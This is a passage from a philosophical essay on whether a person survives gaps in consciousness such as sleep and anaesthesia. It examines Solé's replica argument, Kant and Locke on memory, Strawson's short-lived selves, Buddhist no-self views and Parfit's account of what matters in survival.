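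Labukt also argues that the two sets of cases place conflicting demands on the theory, which needs a generous idea of capacity for what survival requires and a strict one for what is enough. To conclude that the patient survives the second tonsillectomy, Dainton has to let a defective capacity count. But then he would also have to conclude that the woman survives if the aliens damage her neurons until they barely count as a defective capacity, and repair them with neurons from Obama's brain. No stream could have run from her to the person who wakes, and it is even harder to believe that she has survived.

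### Keeping the same matter

The patient in the fourth tonsillectomy woke with the same particles in his brain, even though they had spent some time in a tank of acid. Perhaps a person survives if the same matter produces her experience again. One version of this idea implies that the patient existed the whole time, even while dissolved in acid, which is hard to take seriously. Another implies that he stopped existing and came back, as a watch might when a repairer takes it apart and reassembles it.

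Labukt finds the second version appealing in some ways. According to its simplest form, a person stops existing whenever the relevant matter stops producing consciousness. The woman would not have existed while the surgeon was pulling out her tooth, though her body was on the table, and she would have existed again when she woke. This sounds odd, but it would not change what she has reason to fear or hope for, since she would still be the one with the sore jaw that evening.

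The more serious problem is that brains don't keep the same matter. Labukt thinks we can safely assume that most of the matter now producing a person's experience will leave the brain within a few months. If survival requires the same matter, nobody survives for a whole human lifetime.

If we make an exception for slow replacement, two different people could both be the original woman. Suppose aliens collect the old matter as it leaves the woman's brain over several years, and use it to rebuild the parts that produce consciousness inside a new body. The woman in the new body would be her because she has the original matter, and the other would also be her because the matter in her brain changed slowly in the ordinary way.

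One could add a rule against branching, as Shoemaker did for quasi-memory. Gustafsson (2019), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, finds earlier versions of this rule inadequate and proposes a new one. Dainton's theory may need one too. Erdenk argues that if a person could split in two, Dainton would have to accept that two people with different bodies and brains make up one person. Duncan hopes instead to show that splitting is impossible because consciousness is essentially unified, but he doesn't argue for this in his 2019 paper.

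The theory that people have souls would avoid many of these difficulties. John Foster, who defends a version of the phenomenal approach, holds that consciousness belongs to a soul without parts. Nobody could replace such a soul bit by bit or leave it half damaged, and the person who woke after a gap would be the same person if she had the same soul. Few philosophers now believe in souls. The theory also wouldn't help anyone tell whether the woman who woke was the one who fell asleep, unless there was some way to tell souls apart.

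A few philosophers, including Galen Strawson, accept that the person does not survive the gap. For anyone who rejects that conclusion and doesn't believe in souls, the best option within the phenomenal approach looks like basing identity on a capacity for experience that can be damaged and repaired. On this view, people survive sleep, anaesthesia and most comas, as we ordinarily think, and the least plausible results come from imagined cases of alien surgery. But people also survive sleep and anaesthesia on the psychological and biological theories, so these gaps are no reason to prefer the capacity view.

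### Surviving without being the same person

Gottlieb accepts for the sake of argument that people are fundamentally subjects of experience, and that a subject survives through phenomenal continuity. He denies that this continuity makes the survivor the same person. By "person" he means someone others can hold responsible for her actions, and who can reasonably care about her own future. This is close to Locke's use of the word and narrower than Duncan's, which covers whatever we fundamentally are.

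In one of Gottlieb's cases, a man called John hates Bill and kills him. Just afterwards, a machine wipes out John's memories, beliefs and character without interrupting his stream of consciousness. John becomes cheerful and forgiving, doesn't remember who Bill was and can't imagine killing anyone. Gottlieb thinks that nobody should blame him for the murder. In his view, John is no longer the right one to question about it, although he is the same subject who killed Bill. This goes further than excusing him, as we might excuse a child who knocks over a lamp during a seizure.

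Gottlieb holds to this even if John arranged for the machine himself. He adds that few murderers would choose to do this, because it would be close to death, if not worse. Many readers will still feel that John shouldn't be able to escape blame by erasing himself. Gottlieb needs them to treat that feeling as a wish that somebody be punished for Bill's death.

In his other case, John dies and wakes in an afterlife. His stream continues, but he has no memories, beliefs or desires and can't form any. He can see a sunset or taste lobster, but he can't notice that he is doing so, enjoy it or remember it a moment later. Gottlieb compares all of John's experiences there to hearing a drill outside during an absorbing conversation, before noticing the noise. He concludes that John, before he died, had no self-interested reason to care what this being would go through.

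The obvious objection is that the being in the afterlife might be in agony. Gottlieb replies that pain and painfulness are different. On some theories, a pain hurts only because the person wants it to stop, and this being can't want anything. But if a pain can hurt without any such desire, as many people would assume, John has an excellent reason to care.

Williams's torture case is harder for Gottlieb. There the victim receives new memories and beliefs, and can want the pain to stop as much as anyone. If self-interested concern requires psychological continuity, you have no self-interested reason to fear tomorrow's torture once you know the machine will replace your psychology first. Most people find that very hard to accept. Gottlieb's argument is more convincing about blame than about pain, and the two may depend on different kinds of continuity.

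The woman kept both kinds through her operation. Her brain could still produce experience once the drug had cleared, and she still had her memories and plans. Someone with a severe brain injury may keep one without the other. Gottlieb discusses a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked her to imagine doing certain things while they scanned her brain, and saw the same activity as in healthy volunteers. Gottlieb thinks that even if she was conscious, she had lost what matters in survival unless she could also use her experiences in thought and memory. But if she understood and followed the instructions, she was already using her experiences in that way.

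## Could the person who wakes be someone new?

The woman wakes after her tooth extraction, remembers the needle and assumes that it went into her own hand. A sceptic can agree that the needle went into the hand she has now, and that it stung, but still deny that she was the one who felt it. On this view, which we can call the replacement view, a subject stops existing when her experience stops completely. If experience later starts again in the same brain, it belongs to a new subject, who has the old one's memories and mistakes them for her own. The replacement view is less extreme than the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, because it accepts that the remembered events happened and denies only that they happened to the person who now remembers them.

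A weaker claim is that nobody can know whether this has happened. In 2011 someone wrote to the website AskPhilosophers in distress about a professor's joke that anyone with a problem should go to sleep and let someone else deal with it. The writer asked whether, if a person with identical memories replaced us every morning, everything would seem the same to that person and to everyone else. Two philosophers who replied, Baxter and Stairs (2011), advised the writer not to worry.

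To establish the replacement view, someone has to show that a gap in experience ends a subject, and showing this would also show that we can know it. The weaker claim requires only that the woman would have the same evidence whether or not she was a new subject.

### Solé's replicas

Ricard Solé, who studies complex systems in Barcelona, gives the clearest argument for the replacement view in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007). He uses the example of people who have recovered without lasting harm from several hours of severe hypothermia in which they had no pulse or brain activity. Researchers have deliberately produced a similar state in pigs, and the animals that survived showed no detectable damage to their brains or thinking. Solé expected doctors to do the same with human patients soon. He concludes that such a patient would "never truly wake up", and that someone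 else with the same appearance and memories would wake instead.

His argument uses *A* for the patient's brain and *C* for the patient's stream of consciousness:

1. While *A* is active, it produces *C*.
2. An exact copy of *A*, called *A*′, would produce a different stream, *C*′, if it were active too. No experiment could tell the two brains apart.
3. Suppose that doctors make *A*′ but leave it inactive. They shut down *A*, remove it and put *A*′ in its place. When they start *A*′, it produces *C*′.
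4. No measurement could distinguish the inactive *A* from the inactive *A*′, so the two are equivalent, and one can stand in for the other.
5. So if doctors shut down *A* and simply start it again, it also produces *C*′.

Most people will accept step 2. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who is his molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The twin has exactly the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

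Step 3 is less obvious than Solé suggests, because the copy is working in place of the original rather than beside it. Chalmers discusses the same move in an argument about uploading a man called Dave to a computer. If the biological Dave is still alive, we would naturally say that the digital copy isn't Dave. A pessimist about uploading adds that the copy can't become Dave just because the original dies. But some philosophers hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On their view, the copy might be Dave if the original is gone. Others object that Dave's survival should not depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers says he has no settled view.

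The argument fails at step 4 even if Solé is right about the implanted copy. "Equivalent" can only mean that the two inactive brains are exactly alike. Let *s*(*A*) be the stream that brain *A* produces. According to step 2, *s*(*A*) and *s*(*A*′) differ even though the brains are exactly alike, so which stream a brain produces must depend on something besides what the brain is like. But to get from *s*(*A*′) = *C*′ to *s*(*A*) = *C*′, Solé has to assume that it depends on nothing else, which contradicts step 2.

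The equivalence would also work in the opposite direction. Most people think that restarting *A* would bring back *C*. If the two brains are interchangeable, the implanted copy would also bring back *C*, so the patient would survive even the swap.

Solé's rule even implies that a subject whose experience never stopped could cease to exist, which conflicts with Solé's view that a self lasts as long as its stream of consciousness continues. At the instant when someone makes a working copy of a working brain, no experimenter could tell the two apart. If that makes them equivalent, and the copy goes on to have *C*′, then the original does too, so the original patient would be gone.

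A defender could try to repair the argument by claiming that an active *A* differs from its copy only because it is producing *C*. Once both brains are inactive, each has an equal claim to *C*. They can't both have it, since starting both would produce two streams, so neither does. But this assumes that a brain's history is irrelevant. Suppose a thief makes a perfect copy of the woman's bicycle and leaves it beside hers in the rack overnight. Nobody could tell them apart by inspecting them in the morning, but one is still the bicycle she bought, and a camera above the rack would show which. A film of the operation would likewise show whether the surgeon had swapped the brains.

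Solé's conclusion requires the further premise that only uninterrupted activity can link a brain to its earlier stream. That premise already implies that the patient doesn't survive, so the argument doesn't need the replicas.

Solé's argument would also cover fewer cases than it may seem to, because it concerns a brain that stops working altogether. A sleeping brain is active all night, and most anaesthetised brains stay active too. Solé mentions states in which some brain activity remains only as a subject for further study, and asks how much activity a conscious mind requires. Yet he concludes that the self lasts only if the stream of consciousness "is never interrupted", which would also apply to dreamless sleep.

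### A row of elastic balls

Solé's argument fails, but that doesn't show that the woman was the one who felt the needle. She might appeal to her memory of the sting as her own. Immanuel Kant thought that this kind of evidence could not settle the question. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he examines the argument that the soul is a person because it is conscious of being numerically the same at different times. In a footnote to his reply, he observes that when an elastic ball strikes another like it in a straight line, it passes on all of its motion. He asks us to imagine thinking substances that pass on their thoughts in the same way, together with the consciousness of them. The second would receive the first's states and pass them to the third along with its own. The last would be conscious of every earlier state as its own, though no single person would have had them all.

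In the woman's case, one substance might have felt the toothache, another might have turned off the lamp, and a third might now be lying awake at seven, remembering both. She would say "I had toothache yesterday" just as confidently as if there had been only one substance.

Kant argues that the woman can't rule this out by examining her own consciousness, though he doesn't suggest that it happens. To find out whether an object is the same one as before, people look for something permanent in it while its other features change. When she looks inward for something permanent, she finds only the thought "I", which accompanies all her other thoughts. Kant says that nobody can prove that this thought isn't changing along with the rest. Her thinking of herself as the same wouldn't be enough for an outside observer to conclude that she had lasted.

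Kant's doubt, however, applies even when consciousness has no gaps, since the balls in his example pass on their motion without a pause. He also writes that personality does not immediately end when its activity pauses. A lasting subject, if there is one, can stop thinking for a while and begin again, but staying awake would not create such a subject where none existed.

Locke described a similar possibility nearly a century earlier. In the chapter *Of Identity and Diversity*, he saw no reason why a thinking substance might not seem to remember, "as done by itself, what it never did". He pointed out that people dream of things that never happened and believe them while dreaming. He thought that, until people understood thinking substances better, the best assurance against such transfers was the goodness of God, who would not give one creature the consciousness that brings punishment for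 what another had done. He also thought it more probable that a person's consciousness belongs to a single substance.

But for Locke, a change of substance need not be a change of person. He admitted that sound sleep makes people doubt whether they are the same thinking substance, but replied that this "concerns not personal identity at all". If the same consciousness unites yesterday's actions with today's, there is one person, just as a man who changes his clothes after a night's sleep is still one man. Locke also describes two persons who share a body, one by day and the other by night, but they are two only because neither is ever conscious of what the other does. In the sceptic's case, by contrast, the woman who wakes remembers everything that the woman who fell asleep would have remembered.

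Locke's appeal to God fits awkwardly with this answer. If receiving someone's consciousness makes the new substance part of the same person, then punishing it is just, and God has nothing to prevent. Locke seems to have felt that receiving a past that was really somebody else's would be a misfortune, but his theory was supposed to remove that worry.

The woman's memories are therefore just as likely if she is a replacement as if she was there yesterday, so they aren't evidence for either possibility. A defender of the five-minute hypothesis has to assume that a world with no past began in exactly the state a long past would have produced. The sceptic doesn't have to assume any such coincidence, because if the woman's brain is the one that was there at eleven, it still holds the traces left by the toothache, and whoever wakes up with that brain will remember it.

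The same fact counts slightly against the sceptic. The traces explain everything the woman remembers, whether or not one subject has replaced another, so a replacement would be an extra event that explains nothing further. That is a reason to think a replacement unlikely, but only if it would be an event in addition to what happens in the brain.

### Peter never wakes up as Paul

James observes that when Peter and Paul wake in the same bed, each "mentally reaches back" to only one of the two streams of thought that sleep interrupted. He compares this to an electric current that passes from one buried electrode to another, however much earth lies between them. Peter never takes Paul's past as his own, which perhaps shows that the Peter who wakes is the same Peter who fell asleep.

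James's example shows that Peter's morning thoughts are linked to Peter's evening thoughts and not to Paul's. But the view that a new subject replaces the old one during sleep implies this too. A new subject's thoughts would be linked to Peter's evening because Peter's brain contains traces of that evening. He would also feel the "warmth and intimacy" that James found in people's memories of their own past.

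The feeling that a remembered thought is one's own depends on the memory traces. Suppose someone copied Peter's memories of the evening into Paul's brain overnight. Both men would wake up remembering Peter's last drowsy thoughts, and both would feel that the thoughts were their own. At least one of them would be wrong. The feeling can also be missing when the past is a person's own, as it apparently was for R.B., the injured cyclist who remembered his student days as if they were somebody else's.

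James's claim is more modest than the argument people might build on it. It concerns only how consciousness *feels* after a gap, when a present thought can "regard itself as continuous" with parts of the past, and the sceptic can accept that. His example of Peter and Paul shows that memory and habit are enough for a person to tell which past to take up, whether or not the subject is the same. It is a problem only for someone who thinks a gap would leave a person with no way to tell.

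### The same doubt at breakfast

In *The Sleeper Wakes*, a 2012 column in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Marks argues that someone who doubts that she is the person who went to bed could also doubt that she is the person who began reading his article. She remembers reading the previous sentence, but she would remember it just as well if a series of selves had each duplicated the mental content of the one before. Her evidence doesn't make a replacement more likely during the night than while she was awake.

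Marks says that doubting one's identity after sleep is close to doubting that there is a continuing self, since hardly anyone thinks a person lasts only a day. Many readers will take that as a reason to dismiss the doubt, but Blackmore accepts the consequence in *She won't be me*. She writes that every time she seems to be conscious, "this is a new ephemeral self", and that a moment earlier there may have been a different one or none.

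The comparison between sleep and waking is weaker against a sceptic who thinks that a subject is an unbroken stream. For this sceptic, the night differs from breakfast because one experience leads into the next while the woman eats, but not during a gap. Duncan's argument may even give her certainty, while she eats, that she has lasted as long as a short thought. The comparison shows that memory gives her no special reason to think she was replaced in the night, but it doesn't refute the claim that gaps end subjects.

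In practice, though, even this sceptic can't confine the doubt to the night. The woman relies on memory to claim that her stream has been unbroken since she woke, but she can't remember a gap she didn't notice. If some of the blanks that people report while awake are real gaps, she may have been replaced several times since waking.

The view has stranger consequences for sleep and anaesthesia. Suppose two sleepers are in the same stage of sleep at three in the morning, and one has a dim feeling of being alive while the other feels nothing. On this view, only the first survives the night, though neither of the people who wake can tell which case is hers. Or suppose a deeply anaesthetised patient's EEG goes flat every ten seconds for ten minutes, and each burst of activity in between brings a moment of experience. About sixty subjects would come and go, and the patient would remember none of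 them. A determined sceptic can accept these results, but they make the view much harder to believe than it first seems when put as "a new person wakes each morning".

### The brain on the pillow

Some people compare sleep with teleportation. In science fiction, a transporter takes a traveller apart, sends a description of every particle and builds an exact copy somewhere else. Some argue that if this would kill the traveller, sleep must kill people too. Others argue that because nobody minds going to sleep, nobody should mind the transporter.

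The neurologist Steven Novella rejects both arguments in *The Continuity Problem* (2013). He distinguishes functional continuity, in which the stream of consciousness keeps going, from physical continuity, in which the brain does. A transporter destroys the brain, while a sleeper's brain only moves from one state of activity to another. Novella considers anaesthesia a closer parallel, because it interrupts consciousness more completely, but the brain is still there. (He describes it as "literally turned off", which is an exaggeration for most operations.) The differences are easier to see side by side:

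| Case | Experience continues? | Brain stays active? | Same brain? | Same memories afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hour awake | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sleep with a gap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profound hypothermia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solé's implanted copy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Teleportation | No, or only seemingly | No | No | Yes |

Solé treats the hypothermic patient and the patient with the implanted copy as equivalent, although only the hypothermic patient keeps his brain. Someone who compares sleep with teleportation overlooks the same difference, and also that the brain stays active during sleep.

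Novella is right that the comparison fails. Whether physical continuity also answers the sceptic depends on what a person is. If, as he assumes, "you are your brain", the replacement view is false for sleep and anaesthesia. The woman's husband could confirm this by watching her all night, because he would see that her body, and so her brain, stayed in the bed. Kant drew a similar contrast between matter, which people can see last through time, and the "I", which they can't observe in the same way. The animalist and psychological theories also imply that the same person wakes after an ordinary night, because the organism and the stored memories both last until morning.

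A sceptic who thinks that a subject is a stream of experience will accept that the brain lasted but deny that it was ever the subject. On this view, one brain can have a succession of subjects. Novella says that only physical continuity matters but gives no argument that would persuade such a sceptic, so both sides are relying on a theory of what people are. Almost everyone already believes that people survive the night, which is consistent with Novella's theory but not with the sceptic's.

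### Is there anything left to disagree about?

Perhaps neither theory describes a hidden fact. Suppose a draught blows out a candle and somebody lights it again. Two people could agree about all the physical details, including how long the candle was out, and still argue over whether it is the same flame. Since neither would expect to see anything the other didn't, they would be disagreeing about how to use the word "same".

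*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* describes two views of personal identity that the philosopher Derek Parfit contrasted. On the intuitive view, whether someone is the same person is a "further fact" beyond all the physical and psychological facts. On the reductive view, there is no further fact. If the reductive view is right, the woman and the sceptic agree about everything that happened once they agree that her brain lasted, that its traces gave her these memories and that she had no experience for an hour. The sceptic may use "person" to mean one unbroken stream, in which case one person did end and another began. But this is only another way of saying that there was a gap, not evidence that a death occurred in addition to it.

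A difference that nobody could detect may still be real. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but either he did or he didn't. So to show that there is nothing to find out, the reply needs a positive reason to think that a person consists of the brain, the body and the experiences, with nothing left over. Someone who believes in souls has a reason to deny this. In Kant's example, there is a fact about whether there was one thinking substance or three, even if none of them could discover it.

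The reply therefore works best against sceptics who don't believe in souls, including Solé, who takes consciousness to be a property that emerges from brain activity. His *C*′ has the same contents as the *C* that would have returned on the ordinary view, and is produced in the same brain. The only difference is that *C*′ belongs to someone else. That difference is a further fact of the kind Parfit described, and Solé's account of the brain doesn't explain what it could consist in.

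Many people will still feel that there must be a further fact here, but the strength of that feeling seems to be poor evidence for one. Lying in bed, the woman thinks that either she will taste tomorrow's coffee or she will never experience anything again, and the two seem completely different to her. But when she imagines tasting the coffee, she pictures the cup, the bitterness and the memory of having gone to bed, and she pictures exactly the same things when she imagines a replacement tasting it. The contrast she feels is between somebody waking up and nobody waking up, and the sceptic agrees that somebody will. There may still be a further fact, since the two cases could differ in ways that she can't imagine from the inside.

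### How much of the doubt survives

Solé's proof fails, and so does the argument that sleep must end a person because it resembles being taken apart and rebuilt. Even by the sceptic's own standard, sleep alone would not be enough to replace a person, because people have experiences during much of it.

The claim that a subject ends whenever her experience stops is unsupported but not refuted, and Galen Strawson and others hold a view of this kind without contradicting themselves. But every reason for identifying a person with her conscious life is also open to someone who thinks she survives a gap in experience if she keeps the capacity for consciousness. A defender of the stricter view has to explain why an interruption would end her existence, and the replicas were supposed to provide that explanation. Stairs asks the worried writer why we should think that a person can persist only if there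 is "an unbroken stream of experience".

No test could show whether one of Kant's substances has replaced another behind a person's thoughts. Either way, a brain scan would show the same brain, the woman would give the same answers, and her husband would recognise the same wife. So she can't be absolutely certain that she is the person who felt the needle. Baxter concedes this to the writer, but thinks such scenarios are "no match for your everyday certainty". That certainty alone doesn't prove anything. But if she may trust her memory until she has a reason not to, she may also believe that the sting was hers, because a possibility that would leave all the evidence unchanged gives her no reason to doubt it.

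## What would follow if selves were short-lived?

Galen Strawson accepts that a self ends whenever experience stops, but he doesn't think that anyone dies overnight. In *Metaphysics*, part of his 2009 book *Selves*, he separates three meanings of "subject of experience". On the thick conception, a subject is a whole human being or other animal. On the traditional inner conception, it is a lasting mental presence inside the human being, which can exist without experiencing anything. On the thin conception, a subject exists if and only if there is an experience for it to have. Strawson thinks that if anything deserves the name "self", a thin subject does. *Radical self-awareness* concludes that there is a new subject after every break in experience and none in dreamless sleep, meaning sleep without any experience. The same human being lives through all these breaks.

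On Strawson's reading, Descartes also believed in thin subjects, but ones that last because their thinking never stops. Strawson believes that experience stops all the time. Thomas Nagel explains in *The I in Me*, a review for the London Review of Books, that Strawson goes further in *Selves*. There he holds that even in someone who stays awake, a self ends when the content of experience shifts, and that there is no reason to think any self outlasts the lived present, which is less than a second.

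Strawson argues that an experience needs someone to have it, just as a pain needs someone to feel it. He asks readers to imagine that the brain activity behind their present experience is the only thing in the universe. The experience would still exist, and so would its subject. He concludes that the subject needs nothing beyond that activity.

This shows at most that a brief experience is enough for a subject to exist. Strawson also needs the claim that a subject can't exist without experience, and Shoemaker, in a review of *Selves*, finds no good reason to accept it. A man can't be a husband without a spouse, but he existed before the wedding. Similarly, the woman may be a subject of experience only while she is experiencing something, and still exist when she isn't. Strawson considers a version of this objection, about an "eater" that exists only while it eats. He replies that his definition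 can't by itself show that thin subjects are important, and relies on a further argument that they are more truly single things than a brain is. Someone who thinks that a lasting human being can have a unified experience now and none later doesn't need these extra subjects.

### Two uses of "I"

Strawson can accept almost everything people say about their pasts, because he thinks that "I" has two uses. It refers to a human being in "I'll meet you in front of Carnegie Hall", and to the inner subject that hears the sound in "I hear an oboe". He writes the second use as "I\*". If a woman says that she had toothache yesterday, she is right about the human being. She would be wrong only if she meant that the subject now speaking was there.

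Shoemaker doubts that Strawson's view is coherent. Strawson writes of "the self that I am" and "the human being that I am", which seems to make him identical with two different things. Nagel accepts that there are two uses of "I", but finds it more natural to describe Strawson's conclusion as the view that there are only human beings, and no selves apart from them.

People also differ in how the past feels to them. In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of themselves, considered as selves, as something that was there in the more distant past and will be there in the more distant future. Episodic people do not, although they know they are long-lasting human beings. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He remembers, from the inside, falling out of a boat and the water rushing up towards him, but has no sense that it happened to him\*. *Episodic Ethics*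 (2007) begins with a line from Emily Dickinson: "the mind is such a new place, last night feels obsolete".

Strawson argues that poor memory doesn't explain the difference, because the novelist John Updike had a powerful memory and still felt that he was always just beginning. Strawson suspects the difference is largely genetic. His evidence is informal. He classifies writers from their books (Virginia Woolf as Episodic, Plato as Diachronic) and his friends from knowing them. Nagel says he can't understand what an Episodic life would be like. Shoemaker doesn't doubt Strawson's sincerity but doesn't believe his description of it.

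Even if Strawson describes himself correctly, these feelings are weak evidence about how long selves last, because they vary between people. Selves presumably didn't last longer in Plato than in Woolf, so at least one of the two feelings must be misleading.

Dainton identifies the self with a lasting capacity for experience. In *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019), Xu tries to combine this theory with Strawson's, which compares selves to pearls on a string. Xu objects that Strawson's string is only a timeline, so Xu's teenage self would be no more closely related to Xu now than any other self that existed in those years. Xu therefore replaces the timeline with Dainton's capacity. A person's last experience before a gap in consciousness and their first one after it then belong to different pearls on the same string.

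Xu says that the brief self and the lasting self are one self in two states. This describes sleep naturally, but it leaves little of Strawson's theory. If Xu is right, a "pearl", Strawson's term for a brief self, is just the lasting self while it experiences itself, which is close to what Shoemaker proposed.

### A series without an owner

Strawson ended his 1996 essay in the London Review of Books by suggesting that certain Buddhists may have the best account of the self, since they accept that one exists at any given moment. Many Buddhist philosophers go further and hold that there is only a series of mental and physical events, each of which helps to cause later ones, and nobody who has them. They treat "the woman" as a convenient name for one such series, as "the army" is a name for many soldiers. Many Buddhists also think that belief in a lasting self causes suffering, an idea that the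 lecture *So It Goes* discusses from outside the tradition.

An obvious objection is that nobody could remember anything, because the mind that felt yesterday's toothache would be gone today. The fourth- or fifth-century Indian philosopher Vasubandhu answered that the earlier experience starts a chain of causes within the series of minds, and that under the right conditions this chain produces a memory. One person doesn't remember what another saw because no such chain connects them. When his opponent asks who owns the memory, Vasubandhu replies that its "owner" is simply its cause. His account resembles the modern causal theory of memory, but it doesn't require the past experience to have belonged to the person remembering it.

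In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena argues that the person who faces the consequences of a deed need not be strictly identical with the one who did it, as long as the first arose from the second. He gives the example of a thief who takes mangoes from a tree and protests that they are not the mangoes the owner planted. The king agrees that the thief is still guilty, because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones.

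The example shows that a claim can pass down a line of causes, but not which causes pass on blame. A teacher's thoughts help cause a pupil's thoughts, but nobody punishes the pupil for what the teacher did. The Buddhist has to say what makes a series one person's without assuming that there is one person. *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (Parfit 1999) discusses a similar demand from the philosopher John McDowell, who thought reductive accounts of persons must start from facts we can understand without already understanding how persons persist over time.

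### What Parfit thought matters

Parfit's best-known argument concerns the future. In his example, his body is dying, and so are his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two men wake up, and each seems to remember Parfit's life and has his character. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), calls the man before the operation Wholly and the two men afterwards Lefty and Righty.

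If only one transplant had worked, it seems that Wholly would have survived as the man who woke. His relation to that man is the same when the other transplant works too. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" But Wholly can't be identical with both men, since they are two people and he is one. Parfit concluded that Wholly has what matters in survival without identity. David Lewis replied that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation. Parfit answered that even if Lewis were right, identity would not be what matters.

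In a second argument, Parfit imagined a range of operations that replace more and more of a person with parts from somebody else. The patient has every reason to care about who wakes after the smallest operation and no reason to care after the largest. For the operations in between, the reason seems partial, but people usually think identity is all or nothing.

Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and that its chains of memories and other connections must run forwards in time. Gustafsson objects with one of Parfit's own cases. Suppose a woman takes a sleeping pill at 10:00 that will erase her memory of everything after 10:30, and she falls asleep at 11:00. If only memories count, no chain leads from her thoughts at 10:50 to the person who wakes. She should then be as troubled to learn that she has taken this pill as she would be to learn that she has taken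 a fatal poison, which is absurd.

The theory could allow chains that go backwards and then forwards. Her thoughts at ten to eleven would then be linked to the next morning, because they lead back to ten o'clock, which she will remember when she wakes. But such chains would also link Lefty to Righty, through Wholly, so Lefty should dread Righty's visits to the dentist as he dreads his own.

Counting beliefs and desires as well as memories solves the problem of the pill, since the person who takes it keeps most of her beliefs and desires overnight. However, Lefty might publish a philosophical paper that persuades Righty to adopt many of Lefty's deepest beliefs. Righty's beliefs would then depend on Lefty's, but Lefty would still have no reason to fear Righty's toothache as his own. Gustafsson argues that to exclude such links, the theory must require psychological connections to run through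 a continuing brain, so psychology alone is not what matters. This does not refute the argument from division, because each half of Wholly's brain continues, so one could hold that a continuing brain matters and still deny that identity does.

The writer Holden Karnofsky has adopted a view like Parfit's in his own life. In *What counts as death?*, he says that in an important sense a new person replaces him every moment. He regards his future selves as other people, and cares about them much as he cares about friends and loved ones, because they share his personality, relationships and projects. He would not mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere. He says this is how things feel to him, though he is not sure of it. He invites doubters to try believing it for a week, and expects that they will soon feel normal.

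Perhaps they will, but people can live comfortably with false beliefs. Karnofsky also says the view seems obvious when he thinks of himself ten years ago, because that self feels like a different person. He may feel this only because he has changed so much, and changing doesn't make him a numerically different person.

### An operation, a promise and a crime

Suppose the woman is due to have her molar removed tomorrow. Yesterday she carelessly promised to drive her sister to the airport at the same time, and she now regrets it. Last year she scraped a parked car, drove off and told nobody, which was a crime. What changes if she comes to believe that no self lasts from one day to the next?

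She will probably still be afraid. Strawson wrote in January 1996 that he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March, although it seemed plainly false to him that his January self would be giving it. He attributed the anxiety to an inborn instinct for self-preservation. That explains why her fear would continue, but doesn't show whether it would be reasonable. Parfit could say that she has reason to fear the pain because the patient will be psychologically continuous with her. But Gustafsson notes that Parfit also found it defensible to say that nothing matters in survival.

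Karnofsky's comparison with friends explains her fear of dying in the operation better than her fear of pain. Her death would end her marriage and her work, which she cares about, but a few minutes of pain would hardly interrupt them. If her husband were having the tooth out, she would feel sorry for him and want it to go well, but she would not expect to feel the drill. Most people think their own future pain concerns them in a way that goes beyond such sympathy. Anyone who denies that selves last has to explain this extra concern or admit that it has no basis.

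If selves are short-lived, a patient due to be anaesthetised tomorrow has no reason to fear that the anaesthetic in particular will end her. If a self lasts less than a second, tonight's self will be gone long before the injection. Whatever gives her reason to care about breakfast tomorrow, after a night's sleep, can also give her reason to care about the afternoon, after the anaesthetic.

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objects in *Know thyself* that guilt, remorse, hope and plans need a self that lasts. *Spectator to One's Own Life*, a 2024 reply to Strawson, argues that a life without a sense of lasting would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity. Strawson insists that Episodic people are no less capable of loyalty and friendship. He compares them to musicians, whose playing draws on years of practice that they need not remember. This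 is a good account of how someone could remain trustworthy without looking back much. Keeping a promise is harder to explain, because the woman's good character will not get her sister to the airport unless she knows that she gave her word and considers herself bound by it now. But she can do both without feeling that the same inner subject spoke yesterday.

Karnofsky mentions responsibility only in a footnote. He says it makes sense to hold his future selves responsible for his actions, if only because his actions predict theirs. But prediction can't be the whole reason. If the woman had an identical twin, the scraped car might be some evidence of how the twin drives, but nobody would expect the twin to pay for the damage.

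A simpler reply is that all these practices concern human beings. The neighbour wants to find whoever was driving, and the sister is relying on the woman who answered the phone. The driver has slept on hundreds of nights since last year, and no court would ask whether she had any experience while asleep. If promises and debts depended on an unbroken stream of consciousness, they would lapse whenever someone slept without experience. Strawson can fully accept this reply, since he agrees that the same human being lasts throughout.

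The reply works less well for fear than for promises and crimes. According to Shoemaker, Strawson seems to think that a human being is a subject only because it has short-lived subjects as parts. On that view, the human being who is afraid tonight will be in pain tomorrow, but one short-lived subject feels the fear and another will feel the pain. Someone who finds that troubling will take little comfort from sharing a body with the patient. The problem does not arise if, as Shoemaker thinks, the woman herself feels both.

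### Experience never meets its own absence

Thomas Clark tries to draw comfort from how gaps in consciousness seem to the people who have them. His article for The Humanist, *Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity* (1994), points out that nobody experiences being unconscious. For the patient, the last words before the anaesthetic seem to be followed immediately by the lights of the recovery room. Clark thinks people who dread death as endless darkness wrongly imagine that they will still be there to see it.

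Clark then supposes that doctors could suspend the woman for years and alter her memories and personality in the meantime. After small changes she would wake as herself and feel no pause, while after large enough changes somebody else would wake, also feeling no pause and with the same sense of always having been present. Clark calls this shared sense "generic subjective continuity". He argues that the same holds when an ordinary death is followed by an unrelated birth, even millions of years later. He says the dying should therefore expect this sense of being present to go on in other lives, rather than expect nothingness.

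Clark is right that death is not a dark place where the dead wait. Ryan O'Shea, who presents a programme on extending human life, agrees, but denies that a later person's experience continues an earlier one's. He thinks a single consciousness can survive the loss of all its memories, but cannot jump to a new being after death.

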